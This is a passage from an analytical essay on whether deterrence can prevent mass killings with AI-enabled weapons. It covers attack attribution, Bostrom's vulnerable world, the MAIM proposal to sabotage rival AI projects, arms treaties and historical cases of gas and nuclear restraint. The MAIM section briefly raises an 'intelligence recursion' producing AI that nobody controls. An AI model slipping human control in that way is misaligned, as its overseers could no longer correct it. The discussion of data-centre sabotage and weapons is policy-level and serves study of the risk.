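Investigators have a worse record of identifying who carried out biological attacks. When members of the Oregon commune contaminated salad bars in 1984, health officials at first blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers. Officials learned the truth a year later, after the commune's leader fell out with his deputies and publicly accused them. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the FBI took almost seven years to name a suspect, the army scientist Bruce Ivins, who killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences later concluded that the scientific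 evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from.

Everybody at least knew that the anthrax letters were an attack. A contagious disease could spread for weeks before anyone suspected a deliberate release, and people might then argue about its origin for years, as they still do about COVID-19. A pathogen's genetic sequence might show that somebody had engineered it, but not who.

However, a contagious pathogen may spread back to the country that released it, harming that country even if nobody investigates the attack. A state should therefore add the expected harm to its own people to the right-hand side of the inequality. A government could reduce that harm by vaccinating its population in advance, but mass vaccination against a disease that did not yet exist would be fairly obvious evidence of its plan.

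Governments have become quite good at tracing cyberattacks. In 2014 the FBI blamed North Korea for an attack on the film company Sony Pictures less than four weeks after it became public. Britain and the United States took about eight months to blame Russia's military for NotPetya, a destructive program that spread around the world from Ukraine in June 2017 and did roughly $10 billion of damage. The United States responded with sanctions and, in 2020, criminal charges against six Russian officers it could not arrest, so Russia suffered little even though it had been identified.

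AI could make attackers harder to identify. Analysts often recognise hackers by their habits, such as reused code, working hours or mistakes in a foreign language, but an AI agent that runs on a popular open-weight model and uses public tools may leave few such clues. Attackers who use a commercial AI service leave records there that should help investigators, but they can avoid this by downloading a model instead.

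It is also unclear which cyberattacks would bring serious retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think a vague threat can be enough. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down the US power grid to test the limit. This is weak evidence that the threat works, since a rival at peace with the United States has little reason to take down its grid. Even if the threat does prevent an attack, it has not stopped hackers whom the American government links to China from spending years inside the networks of American utilities, apparently to prepare for a war.

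Drones leave wreckage, and investigators can often identify a military model from its parts. Consumer drones reveal less about the attacker because anyone can buy them. The launch site may not identify the attacker either. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled more than a hundred small drones into Russia in lorries and launched them near air bases, including one in Siberia. Ukraine claimed responsibility, but a group that wanted to stay anonymous could copy the method.

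Sometimes a victim knows who attacked it and does little. In September 2019 drones and missiles hit an oil plant at Abqaiq and briefly halved Saudi Arabia's oil production. The Houthis claimed responsibility, the American and Saudi governments blamed Iran, and neither bombed Iran in response. An attack that killed 10,000 people would surely have provoked a stronger reaction, so cases like Abqaiq and NotPetya probably understate the chance of retaliation after a massacre.

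### Who has something to lose

The table gives a rough judgement of how strongly fear of the consequences would deter each kind of actor.

| | Great power | Isolated regime | Terrorist group | Lone attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear missile | Strongly | Strongly, unless it expects to fall anyway | Cannot get one | Cannot get one |
| Engineered pathogen | Fairly strongly, partly because the disease could come home | Less, if it thinks nobody would know | Weakly | Hardly at all |
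| Cyberattack that kills thousands | Fairly strongly | Moderately | Weakly, but probably lacks the ability | Weakly, but almost certainly lacks the ability |
| Drone attack on a city | Strongly | Strongly if it attacks directly, less through a proxy | Moderately if it governs territory, otherwise weakly | Weakly, but could launch few drones |

A great power has more to lose than anyone else, but it is also the hardest to punish. If it has nuclear weapons, its victim has to worry about how it would respond to retaliation, and may settle for sanctions. This makes retaliation less likely after a mid-sized attack, such as a cyberattack that kills several hundred people. It matters much less after an attack that kills a hundred thousand, because the victim's government would be under overwhelming pressure to respond.

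An isolated regime usually wants to survive, which makes it easier to deter than its reputation suggests. But deterrence depends on how much worse off an attack would leave the regime. Further sanctions are a weak threat to a country already under nearly all of them, so only the threat of force remains. And if the regime's leaders already expect to lose power and die, retaliation adds almost nothing to what they face. Deterrence is therefore least reliable when a regime is losing a war, which is also when an AI weapon may look most useful to it.

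Terrorist groups vary more than states in how much they have to lose. One that governs territory, as the Islamic State once did, has almost as much at stake as a state. A cell of ten people has little to lose except its members' lives, which they may be willing to give up. Even such a cell may have a state sponsor, which is easier to deter. Lieber and Press argue that few governments sponsor terrorists and few terrorist groups have foreign sponsors, so once investigators identified the group, they would have a short list of possible sponsors. That argument applies to weapons that a group can't get without a state's help. It doesn't apply when a group builds its own pathogen with an open-weight model, because there is no sponsor to threaten.

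The threat of punishment cannot deter a lone attacker who expects to die. The penalty in the inequality is then close to zero, so better attribution cannot raise the product. The remaining way to deter such an attacker is to lower the chance of success. Someone willing to die for a massacre may be much less willing to die for an attack that makes six people ill, so good defences may deter people whom threats cannot.

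### People who want destruction whatever it costs them

Nick Bostrom built an argument on such people in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn might contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is a world where anyone could cause a nuclear explosion at home with ordinary materials. He thinks civilisation would not survive this while police cannot reliably prevent crimes and no authority can enforce rules on every state.

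The argument also depends on Bostrom's claim that any large population includes a few people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered terribly for it, whether from ideology, hatred or madness. He calls them the "apocalyptic residual", and because of them deterrence can fail even if it works on everyone else.

Deterrence that is more than good enough for nine nuclear states would fail if a million people were able to attack. Suppose that punishment and ordinary decency together restrain 99.999 per cent of those who are able to attack. The expected number left unrestrained is then 0.00009 among nine governments, but ten among a million people.

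Bostrom does not say that such a technology exists. His threshold is also much higher than a million deaths. He means devastation at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population. No AI weapon discussed so far is as easy to use as his home-made bomb. A contagious pathogen comes closest, but it still takes materials and a laboratory.

Sceptics usually reply that people who want mass death are few and mostly incompetent. Brian Jenkins, a terrorism researcher at the RAND Corporation, wrote in the 1970s that terrorists wanted many people watching rather than many people dead. He later revised this because attacks such as those of 11 September 2001 showed that some groups wanted both. The evidence of incompetence among plotters is stronger. In *The Terrorism Delusion*, John Mueller and Mark Stewart (2012) reviewed about fifty Islamist plots against the United States since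 2001 and found that most of the plotters were muddled and amateurish, and that some were so inept they could hardly have done anything without an undercover agent's help.

There can't have been many competent people who tried to kill thousands, because they would often have succeeded and everyone would have noticed. This holds even if lists of failed plots mostly show the incompetent people whom police caught. The reply therefore describes the past well, but one half of it may stop being true. AI does not give anyone a new wish to kill, but it could correct a plotter's mistakes, as Amodei fears. It may be less able to supply patience and discretion, which plotters also tend to lack.

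If deterrence does not work on these people, they have to be stopped in other ways. Bostrom considers two changes that could protect a vulnerable world. One is policing that can prevent almost any crime, which might require constant surveillance of everyone. The other is much stronger global governance. He admits that both could be dangerous. Surveillance on that scale would give a government most of what it needs for a tyranny, and governments have killed far more people than lone attackers. DNA screening and limits on explosives are much milder, and whether they would be enough depends on how easy the weapon becomes to get and use.

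### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for deterrence in AI is aimed at states. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They called their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the condition in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after being attacked. As Hendrycks and Khoja explain it, the argument goes like this:

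1. A state that alone had "superintelligence", meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, could invent weapons faster than anyone could respond. It might even make its rivals' nuclear weapons useless.
2. Rivals could not rely on its promises, so they would regard the project as a threat to their survival.
3. The likeliest route to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research on the next generation of AI without people. This could also produce AI that nobody controls, which would alarm even the state's allies.
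4. Rivals can sabotage the project. Data centres are too large and hot to hide easily, most AI companies have lax security, and the supply of the best chips is fragile.
5. Each state therefore expects its rivals to disrupt any bid for dominance, starting with espionage and hacking and, if those fail, going as far as attacks on the data centres themselves.
6. Knowing this, states have a reason not to try, and to accept inspections that let them prove it.

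MAIM is less like nuclear deterrence than its name suggests. Under MAIM, states threaten to sabotage an AI project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as they do under mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. They conclude that MAIM does not need attribution, because a state that expects its data centre to fail has less reason to build it, whoever causes the failure. In terms of the inequality, MAIM works mainly by lowering the chance of success.

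Critics have disputed several of the steps. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one state could get a decisive lead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an unbeatable one. They add that most of the leading companies are planning for a recursion, and that governments cannot base their security on the hope that it will fail.

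A state has to know which act will bring sabotage, and several critics say that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) does not specify one. Hendrycks and Khoja draw the red line at a recursion, in which AI carries out AI research autonomously. They argue that precise lines are not essential, because ambiguity and continuing talks can also shape what a rival expects. But a recursion may not begin on any particular day. A company that hands a little more of its research to AI each month could move from assisted to fully autonomous research without any visible step, and outsiders would find the change even harder to see. David Abecassis also objects that a recursion might last only days or weeks, too short for rivals to react. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have it lasting months to years.

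Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues worry that a state with poor intelligence about a rival's AI progress would attack too early, and Jason Ross Arnold worries about sudden, unforeseen advances. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence has these problems, with or without mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), and that their proposals for inspecting data centres and tracking chips would reduce them. This is a fair answer if states agree to the inspections. Until they do, a policy that encourages states to prepare sabotage could make a mistaken attack more likely.

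Rehman and colleagues also point out that a state that stops its programme loses about as much as it would if a rival sabotaged it. So it may as well try to finish. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that winning is worth 1,000 and a sabotaged project wastes 50. A state with only a 5 per cent chance of finishing has an expected gain of 50 and an expected loss of 47.5, so it should race. Sabotage would have to work more than 95 per cent of the time to deter it.

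Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage is useful even if the rival keeps going, because protecting a project against it takes money and time, and a state that ignores repeated warnings reveals its intentions. They also expect the pressure to escalate. If the penalty for losing the race were 1,000 instead of 50, the state would need a 50 per cent chance of finishing before racing made sense. But a penalty that large would mean something close to war, and a threat of war against a nuclear-armed state is less believable than a threat to hack its computers. The comparison with Iran is not very reassuring, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and by 2026 the United States was openly at war with it.

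Two parts of the reply are also in tension. Early sabotage is supposed to serve as a warning to a rival that others are alarmed and will go further. The warning works only if the rival realises that somebody caused the malfunction and has some idea who, so MAIM seems to need attribution after all.

Even if every reply succeeds, MAIM would deter a state from seeking dominance through AI but would not deter a massacre. Its target is a huge data centre training the world's most capable AI. Neither a government that attacked a city with drones nor a terrorist with a downloaded model would have such a project to sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* deals with terrorists mainly through non-proliferation, which means keeping dangerous models and the best chips out of their hands. MAIM would affect the risk of mass killing only indirectly. It might stop a state from gaining the kind of lead that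 Pimpale thinks could defeat a second strike, or it might start a war between nuclear-armed states.

### Treaties as a second restraint

A treaty can help deterrence by stating which acts are forbidden, and inspections can make a violator easier to identify. The treaties on nuclear and biological weapons have had very different results. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allows only five states to have nuclear weapons and requires inspections of nuclear material in the rest. North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, but there are still only nine nuclear states. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspectors, and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

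Inspections seem to matter, but they require something inspectors can detect. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors enforced a 1987 treaty that banned one type of Soviet missile but allowed another that looked the same from outside. The inspectors told the two apart with a detector that measured the neutrons their warheads gave off. Nothing similar exists for AI, because a piloted drone and an autonomous one can be the same machine with different software, and someone can install the software after the inspectors leave. A limit on the number of small armed drones would be easier to check than a ban on autonomy, but armies that now use them by the million are very unlikely to accept one.

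Fujimoto and Benz also note that private companies lead AI development, whereas governments built the first nuclear weapons, and that AI changes quickly while negotiations take years. They still consider arms control a success and want AI researchers to help design it. But such agreements can end easily. Among their examples, the United States left the treaty on anti-missile defences in 2002 and the 1987 missile treaty in 2019, and New START expired in 2026.

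No treaty specifically restricts autonomous weapons. Talks on them take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations agreement that already limits weapons such as blinding lasers and incendiary bombs. In 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, asked states to ban autonomous weapons by 2026. They repeated the appeal in August 2026 because nothing had happened, according to The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026).

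Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that 163 countries voted for a resolution in late October, before the convention's review conference in November. He takes the vote as a sign of broad support for controls. A group of seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty text in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower plan, with 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028.

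The conference agreed to less than either. According to Jurist, a legal news service, the convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, and the United States and Russia opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. Instead, a group of government experts will work on an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only at the end whether it should be legally binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward", but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding agreement (ICRC, 2026).

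Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons could negotiate one without the major powers, as supporters of the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines did. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts the possible backers, though Jurist describes some of them as only open to negotiating such an instrument. The landmine treaty reduced the use of mines even though the United States, Russia and China never joined. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving it because they feared Russia. A ban on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure, and the states most able to build large swarms would probably never join.

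A treaty would not deter terrorists, but it could make them less dangerous by limiting how many small autonomous weapons armies buy, and so how many terrorists could steal or find on the black market.

### What the American and Chinese leaders said

Outside the treaty talks, the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI, set up a regular dialogue on AI in September 2026 and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Such a channel could help deterrence modestly. If an AI agent of unknown origin shut down an American power station, Beijing could quickly deny responsibility or offer evidence. This might prevent retaliation against the wrong country, but only if Washington believed Beijing.

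Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day before the Geneva conference was due to end. According to China's account, published by its embassy in Sierra Leone as *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi called on both countries to prevent the security risks of AI and keep it "always under human control". Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

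Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, made the more specific claim a day later. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that the two presidents agreed humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. He then described the agreement more narrowly, as a rule against launching a "major military operation" without a human. Under the narrower version, an officer could order an attack and leave thousands of drones to choose their own victims, since a person would have launched the operation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

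A rule that keeps people involved mainly protects against machines that make mistakes or start a war by accident. It offers much less protection against a leader who wants a massacre, because that leader is the human in charge. The rule would restrain such a leader only if it required many people to take part, some of whom might refuse.

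## Whether extreme leaders have held back, and why

If a leader wants a massacre, one remaining hope is that he will not use the worst weapons. Sceptics cite Hitler, who had thousands of tons of nerve agent but did not use it in battle, even as he was losing the war.

### Hitler's nerve agents

Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company I. G. Farben, discovered the nerve agent tabun in December 1936 while looking for new insecticides. Two years later he made sarin, which was about ten times as toxic. The Allies had no comparable weapons and did not know about Germany's. A factory at Dyhernfurth, in what is now Poland, began producing tabun in 1942 and had made roughly 12,000 tons by the end of the war. Three powerful Nazis, Martin Bormann, Joseph Goebbels and Robert Ley, urged Hitler to use the new gases, according to von Hippel (2022), an environmental scientist who writes about the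 history of chemistry.

Otto Ambros, the I. G. Farben director in charge of production, left the fullest account of how Hitler saw the question. In testimony published in Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume VII*, he described a meeting at Hitler's headquarters on 15 May 1943. For most types of gas, Germany had less than half of what the General Staff wanted, and Hitler kept asking what the other side had. Hitler accepted that countries with oil could make more mustard gas, but thought only Germany had tabun. Ambros replied that chemists had described tabun in print as early as 1902 and that sarin appeared in patents. He added, according to the rest of the transcript on the history website PHDN, that other countries could soon make far more of both than Germany.

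Ambros was wrong about the Allies. Von Hippel suggests that Ambros noticed American journals had stopped publishing research on similar chemicals and was misled. American censors were hiding work on the insecticide DDT. Luck may therefore have helped prevent nerve gas attacks.

But Ambros told this story as a defendant at Nuremberg, where it helped him to appear as the man who had talked Hitler out of using chemical weapons. Few documents exist to check it against. Schmaltz (2017) explains in *Chemical Weapons Research on Soldiers and Concentration Camp Inmates in Nazi Germany* that German military agencies and companies systematically destroyed their records on chemical weapons from the autumn of 1944, on orders that officials gave only by word of mouth.

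The mistake may not have mattered much, because even without nerve agents the Allies had mustard gas and a growing fleet of bombers to drop it. In May 1942 Churchill threatened to spread gas warfare across Germany if Hitler used gas on the Soviet Union. In Famous Trials' *Cross-Examination of Albert Speer*, Hitler's armaments minister testifies that all sensible army officers thought gas warfare insane, because Allied air superiority would bring catastrophe to unprotected German cities.

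Fear of retaliation explains Hitler's decisions in 1943 better than his decisions in 1945. By the last weeks of the war, Speer said, Hitler no longer cared whether Germany survived. The retaliation term in the deterrence inequality had fallen almost to zero for him, yet he still did not use nerve agents.

Practical obstacles probably mattered more by then. The National Interest's *Chemical Weapons* describes Germany's bomber fleet as a "skeleton force" by the summer of 1944. Germany could have put gas in the V-1 flying bombs and V-2 rockets it fired at London, but von Hippel reports that its experts thought this would add little to the damage or terror. Earlier in the war, Germany had the bombers but little or no nerve agent, and it was winning without gas. It had the agents, some means of delivering them and a strong reason to try only for a short period, perhaps 1943 and early 1944, when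 Allied retaliation would have been devastating.

Trench Art's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War That Didn't Happen*, a popular article, repeats Hermann Göring's explanation of why Germany did not start a chemical war. Göring, the head of the air force, said the army relied so heavily on horses that an Allied gas attack would have crippled its supplies. This is plausible, since Germany invaded the Soviet Union with more than 600,000 horses. But it is a reason to fear retaliation, not a separate explanation for Germany's restraint.

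Some historians also point to Hitler's own experience of mustard gas, which temporarily blinded him in 1918. Ambros had the impression that Hitler himself did not want to use gas. But the evidence for a deep aversion is thin. When Speer asked in late 1944 for permission to stop making nerve agents, Hitler told him production had to continue whatever happened.

### Victims who could not retaliate

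Hitler's regime murdered about a million people with hydrogen cyanide at Auschwitz, and more than a million others with carbon monoxide at camps such as Treblinka and Sobibor. Schmaltz notes that neither gas was suitable as a weapon in the open air, because both disperse too quickly. The camps are therefore not evidence that Hitler would have used nerve agents in battle, but they make it unlikely that he held back because of a moral objection to gas.

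In September 1939, retreating Polish troops blew up a bridge at Jasło, apparently using mustard gas mines by mistake. The gas injured 14 German soldiers, two of whom died. Germany now had a pretext to use gas on Poland, whose allies, Britain and France, could have retaliated, but it did not. Instead, SS doctors put mustard gas on the arms of 31 prisoners at the Sachsenhausen concentration camp to test treatments for the burns.

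Allied threats did not protect such prisoners. In September 1944 a small group, the Hebrew Committee of National Liberation, asked the American Joint Chiefs of Staff to threaten Germany with gas unless it stopped gassing Jews. The historian John Ellis van Courtland Moon writes in *Pressing at the Limits* that the chiefs rejected the request as outside their remit. Their advisers had warned that the threat would not stop the killing and that carrying it out would start an unrestricted gas war. Moon thinks the more basic reason was that Roosevelt and Churchill had made their threats to hold the alliance together, and the Jews of occupied Europe had no government in it.

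### One ruler, different victims

Rulers differ in so many ways that comparing them with each other is little help in understanding deterrence. Comparing how the same ruler treated different victims is more informative, because his character stays roughly the same.

| Ruler | Used poison gas on | Did not use it, or hardly did, on |
|---|---|---|
| Mussolini | Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Britain and its allies, 1940–43 |
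| Japan's wartime leaders | China, 1937–45 | The United States, 1941–45 |
| Hitler | Prisoners in the camps | Allied armies and cities |
| Nasser (Egypt) | Royalists in Yemen, 1963–67 | Israel, 1967 |
| Saddam Hussein (Iraq) | Iran and Iraqi Kurds in the 1980s | The US-led coalition and Israel, 1991 |
| Bashar al-Assad (Syria) | Rebel-held areas, 2013 and 2017 | Israel, which repeatedly bombed Syria |

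In every row, the victims in the middle column had little or no ability to retaliate with the same kind of weapon, while those in the last column could have done at least as much damage in return. Italy had signed the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty against using chemical and biological weapons in war, but Science History Institute's *Know Your World War I Chemical Weapons* notes that the League of Nations did not stop Italy's attacks on Ethiopia.

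According to Walter Grunden's chapter in *One Hundred Years of Chemical Warfare* (Friedrich, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2017), Japan used chemical weapons on more than 2,000 occasions, almost all of them in China. Many soldiers there had no gas masks. Most attacks used tear gas or irritant smoke, but some were lethal. At Yichang in October 1941, Japanese gas killed 600 people. Estimates of total casualties range from about 37,000 to 80,000. Grunden describes only a few uses against American forces, including two with toxic smoke on Guadalcanal in January 1943.

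Hideki Tojo, Japan's prime minister for most of the Pacific war, told American interrogators that he had feared US industrial capacity. He also said he had felt bound by international law, which is hard to believe given what his army did in China. Japan's commanders acted as if they feared retaliation. In the summer of 1944 they recalled gas munitions from the front so that a desperate unit could not provoke it by using them.

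Roosevelt tried to extend this protection to China. In June 1942 he announced that the United States would treat further gas attacks on the Chinese as attacks on itself. Japan nevertheless increased its use of lethal gas in China in 1942 and 1943. The United States did not yet have enough chemical weapons in the Pacific to carry out the threat, and Japan may have doubted that it would do so on China's behalf.

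Saddam Hussein's forces used mustard gas and nerve agents on Iran for years, and in March 1988 they used chemical weapons to kill at least 3,200 people in the Kurdish town of Halabja. In January 1991, before the war over Kuwait, President George H. W. Bush warned him of the strongest possible response if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons. Iraq then fired about 40 missiles at Israel, all with conventional warheads, and did not use gas on the coalition. That March, after the ceasefire, his forces dropped sarin on Shia rebels in southern Iraq, according to the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that later investigated his weapons.

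Bush's threat may not fully explain why Saddam didn't use gas. The same letter warned him not to destroy Kuwait's oil installations, yet Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells. Gas may also have been less useful to him because coalition aircraft had grounded his air force and coalition soldiers had protective suits. Grunden makes a similar point about Japan, whose army found gas more useful for attacking across open country in China than for defending small islands at close range. Rulers may hold back against strong enemies partly because gas works badly against well-equipped armies.

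In Syria, a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta in August 2013 killed between several hundred and 1,400 people. Barack Obama had said a year earlier that using chemical weapons would cross a red line. He did not order a strike, but the prospect of one helped persuade Assad to give up his declared stockpile. Assad's forces used sarin again in 2017. As in China, a foreign government's threat protected people less well than their own ability to retaliate might have.

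A leader's character still matters, though perhaps less than one would expect. In July 1944 Churchill told his chiefs of staff that it was "absurd to consider morality" in deciding whether to use gas. He wanted plans to drench German cities with it if the V-weapons became a serious threat to London, but the chiefs opposed the idea and he gave way. Roosevelt detested chemical weapons and refused requests to use them on Japanese island defences, even though doing so might have saved many American lives. The two allies faced similar enemies but took very different views, and Churchill, who wanted to use gas, was not an extreme leader by any usual standard.

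These cases do not support treating restraint and deterrence as separate protections, as the sceptics do. Most of the restraint extreme rulers have shown looks like deterrence. Where the victims could not retaliate, as with Jews in the camps or Kurds in Halabja, the restraint largely disappeared. A government that used autonomous drones against a minority inside its own borders would also be attacking people who could not retaliate.

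### Rulers with nuclear weapons

Three of the most repressive governments of the past century have had nuclear weapons. Stalin's had them from 1949 until his death in 1953, Mao's from 1964 until his death in 1976, and the Kim family's in North Korea since 2006. None has used them in war. All three faced the United States or the Soviet Union, which had far larger arsenals, so it is unclear from these cases whether good sense or fear of retaliation held them back.

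Stalin and Mao killed millions of people in the Soviet Union and tens of millions in China through executions, labour camps and famines caused by their policies, without using weapons of mass destruction. A ruler who controls the police and the food supply doesn't need such weapons to kill his own people. North Korea has not used its chemical weapons in a war, but in 2017 its agents arranged the murder of Kim Jong Un's half-brother at a Malaysian airport with the nerve agent VX. The regime apparently had no objection to using a chemical weapon against one man who could not retaliate.

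The most troubling case is Fidel Castro, who had no nuclear weapons of his own. On 26 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, he expected an American attack within days. He wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that if the United States invaded Cuba to occupy it, the Soviet Union should never let the Americans strike first with nuclear weapons. Khrushchev understood this as a proposal for a Soviet first strike and rejected it. In 1992 Castro told a conference in Havana that he would have favoured using nuclear weapons against an invasion, and that he had taken for granted that Cuba would be destroyed.

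Castro knew who would retaliate and how. The threat did not deter him because he thought his government was about to be destroyed anyway and saw a nuclear war as a just defence. Nobody can know whether he would have given the order, since recommending a launch is easier than ordering one. But his letter is better evidence than Mao's record about a leader who expects to be overthrown, because Mao's government never came so close to an invasion.

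### The nuclear taboo

Fear of retaliation does not easily explain why nuclear states have not used their weapons on countries without any since 1945. Nina Tannenwald, a political scientist at Brown University, argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that a moral taboo developed after the war and made leaders regard nuclear use as almost unthinkable. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea or Vietnam, even when it was losing ground. In 1953 John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, complained about the "false distinction" between nuclear and other weapons. His complaint is good evidence for the taboo because it shows that even an official who did not share it felt its effect.

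Other explanations fit some of the same cases. North Vietnam had nuclear-armed allies, and the jungle offered few good targets. Surveys also suggest that the public's objections to using nuclear weapons are weaker than one might hope. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found in 2017 that a clear majority of Americans would approve of a nuclear strike that killed two million Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers.

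Tannenwald's evidence comes mostly from American decisions, so it is least useful for judging the rulers people worry about most. A taboo could still restrain a ruler who feels no horror at using nuclear weapons if his generals do, or if he fears losing his allies. Russia has not used nuclear weapons in Ukraine, which has none. Either the taboo or fear of retaliation could explain this, because Russia's partner China publicly opposed nuclear use in 2022 and the United States privately threatened severe consequences.

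A taboo against one weapon also may not cover the next. After Germany's defeat, George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, proposed using gas in an invasion of Japan. Moon, whom Grunden cites, says the proposal failed on moral and policy grounds. Within months the US government destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs, which were too new to be taboo and which Japan could not answer in kind. Drone swarms are also too new to be taboo, but the revulsion against biological weapons already applies to a pathogen made with an AI model's help.

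### How little 81 clean years prove

People often take 81 years without nuclear use in war as proof that the risk is low. Suppose the chance of nuclear use is the same every year, and call it *p*. The chance of 81 years in a row without any is then (1 − *p*)⁸¹. A common convention is to rule out any value of *p* that would make the observed record less than 5 per cent likely, so the highest value that survives satisfies:

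**(1 − p)⁸¹ = 0.05**

Statisticians use a shortcut for this called the rule of three. After *n* trials without an event, the upper limit is about 3 ÷ *n*. Here the limit is 3 ÷ 81, or about 3.7 per cent a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one use over the next 50 years would be about 85 per cent.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 years without nuclear use | Chance of at least one use in the next 50 years |
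|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 5% |
| 1% | 44% | 39% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 85% |
| 10% | 0.02% | 99.5% |

The record is strong evidence against a yearly risk of 10 per cent, but it barely helps to distinguish 0.1 per cent from 1 per cent. The 3.7 per cent figure is an upper limit, not a best estimate, and it covers any nuclear use in war, including a single small bomb that kills a few thousand soldiers.

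The calculation wrongly assumes that the risk is constant and that the years are independent. The risk was surely higher in October 1962 than in October 1995, and an arms race or a hostile government can last for decades. If AI makes nuclear war more likely, the past record also understates the future risk. And nobody would be here to count the years if a nuclear war had ended civilisation, so anyone who counts them will find no such war. This bias affects only the estimate for the very worst wars, because a limited one would leave plenty of people to record it.

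The record for extreme rulers is even shorter. Stalin, Mao and the Kims have had nuclear weapons for a combined total of about 36 years, so by the rule of three, the yearly risk for each such government could be as high as about 8 per cent. At that rate, such a government would have a nearly 60 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon within ten years. These years also come from only three regimes, so they are far from being independent trials.

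The record of AI weapons is even shorter. If capable models and cheap drones have existed together for about three years without anyone using them for a massacre, solving (1 − *p*)³ = 0.05 gives an upper limit of 63 per cent for *p*, the annual probability of such an attack. The absence of a massacre so far is therefore almost no evidence that there won't be one.

### People who refused

Nuclear weapons might have been used during those 81 years if particular people had followed procedure. On 27 October 1962, the day after Castro wrote his letter, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo, to the surface. According to a crew member's later account, the exhausted captain thought war might have begun and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, helped calm him,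 and the submarine surfaced. Witnesses disagree about how close the captain came to firing.

Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* describes a second case, from September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five, and he treated the report as a false alarm. The system had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might also have recognised the mistake, so nobody knows whether he prevented a war.

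Brookings argues that an AI system trained on the doctrine of the time might have recommended retaliation in response to Petrov's false alarm. That is speculation. A model trained today could have learned Petrov's now-famous reasoning, but the next false alarm may not resemble his. Brookings' account of the missile crisis also shows that subordinates are not always more cautious than their leaders. Almost all of Kennedy's advisers recommended air strikes on Cuba, but he chose a naval blockade and negotiation.

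Unlike Arkhipov and Petrov, who had to decide whether an attack was real, Speer knew what his leader wanted. He testified that he cut off the chemicals the nerve agent factories needed after Hitler refused to stop production, and that production ended around the turn of the year. In March 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's bridges, factories and transport so that the Allies could not use them. Speer travelled around the country persuading commanders and officials to delay or ignore the order.

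Speer's testimony helped save his life, and historians think he exaggerated his role. Many factory managers and local officials had their own reasons not to blow up the places where they worked. Cutting off new supplies of nerve agent also left thousands of tons in storage.

Albert Speer, the armaments minister who finally refused to support the use of gas, was not a humane man. Under cross-examination he admitted that he had approved of bringing foreign workers to Germany by force and had not objected to deporting 100,000 Hungarian Jews to work on underground aircraft factories. One reason he gave for opposing gas was that a defeated Germany would have to answer for the crime. So subordinates, like rulers, may hold back mainly when their own side would suffer.

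### When machines carry out the order

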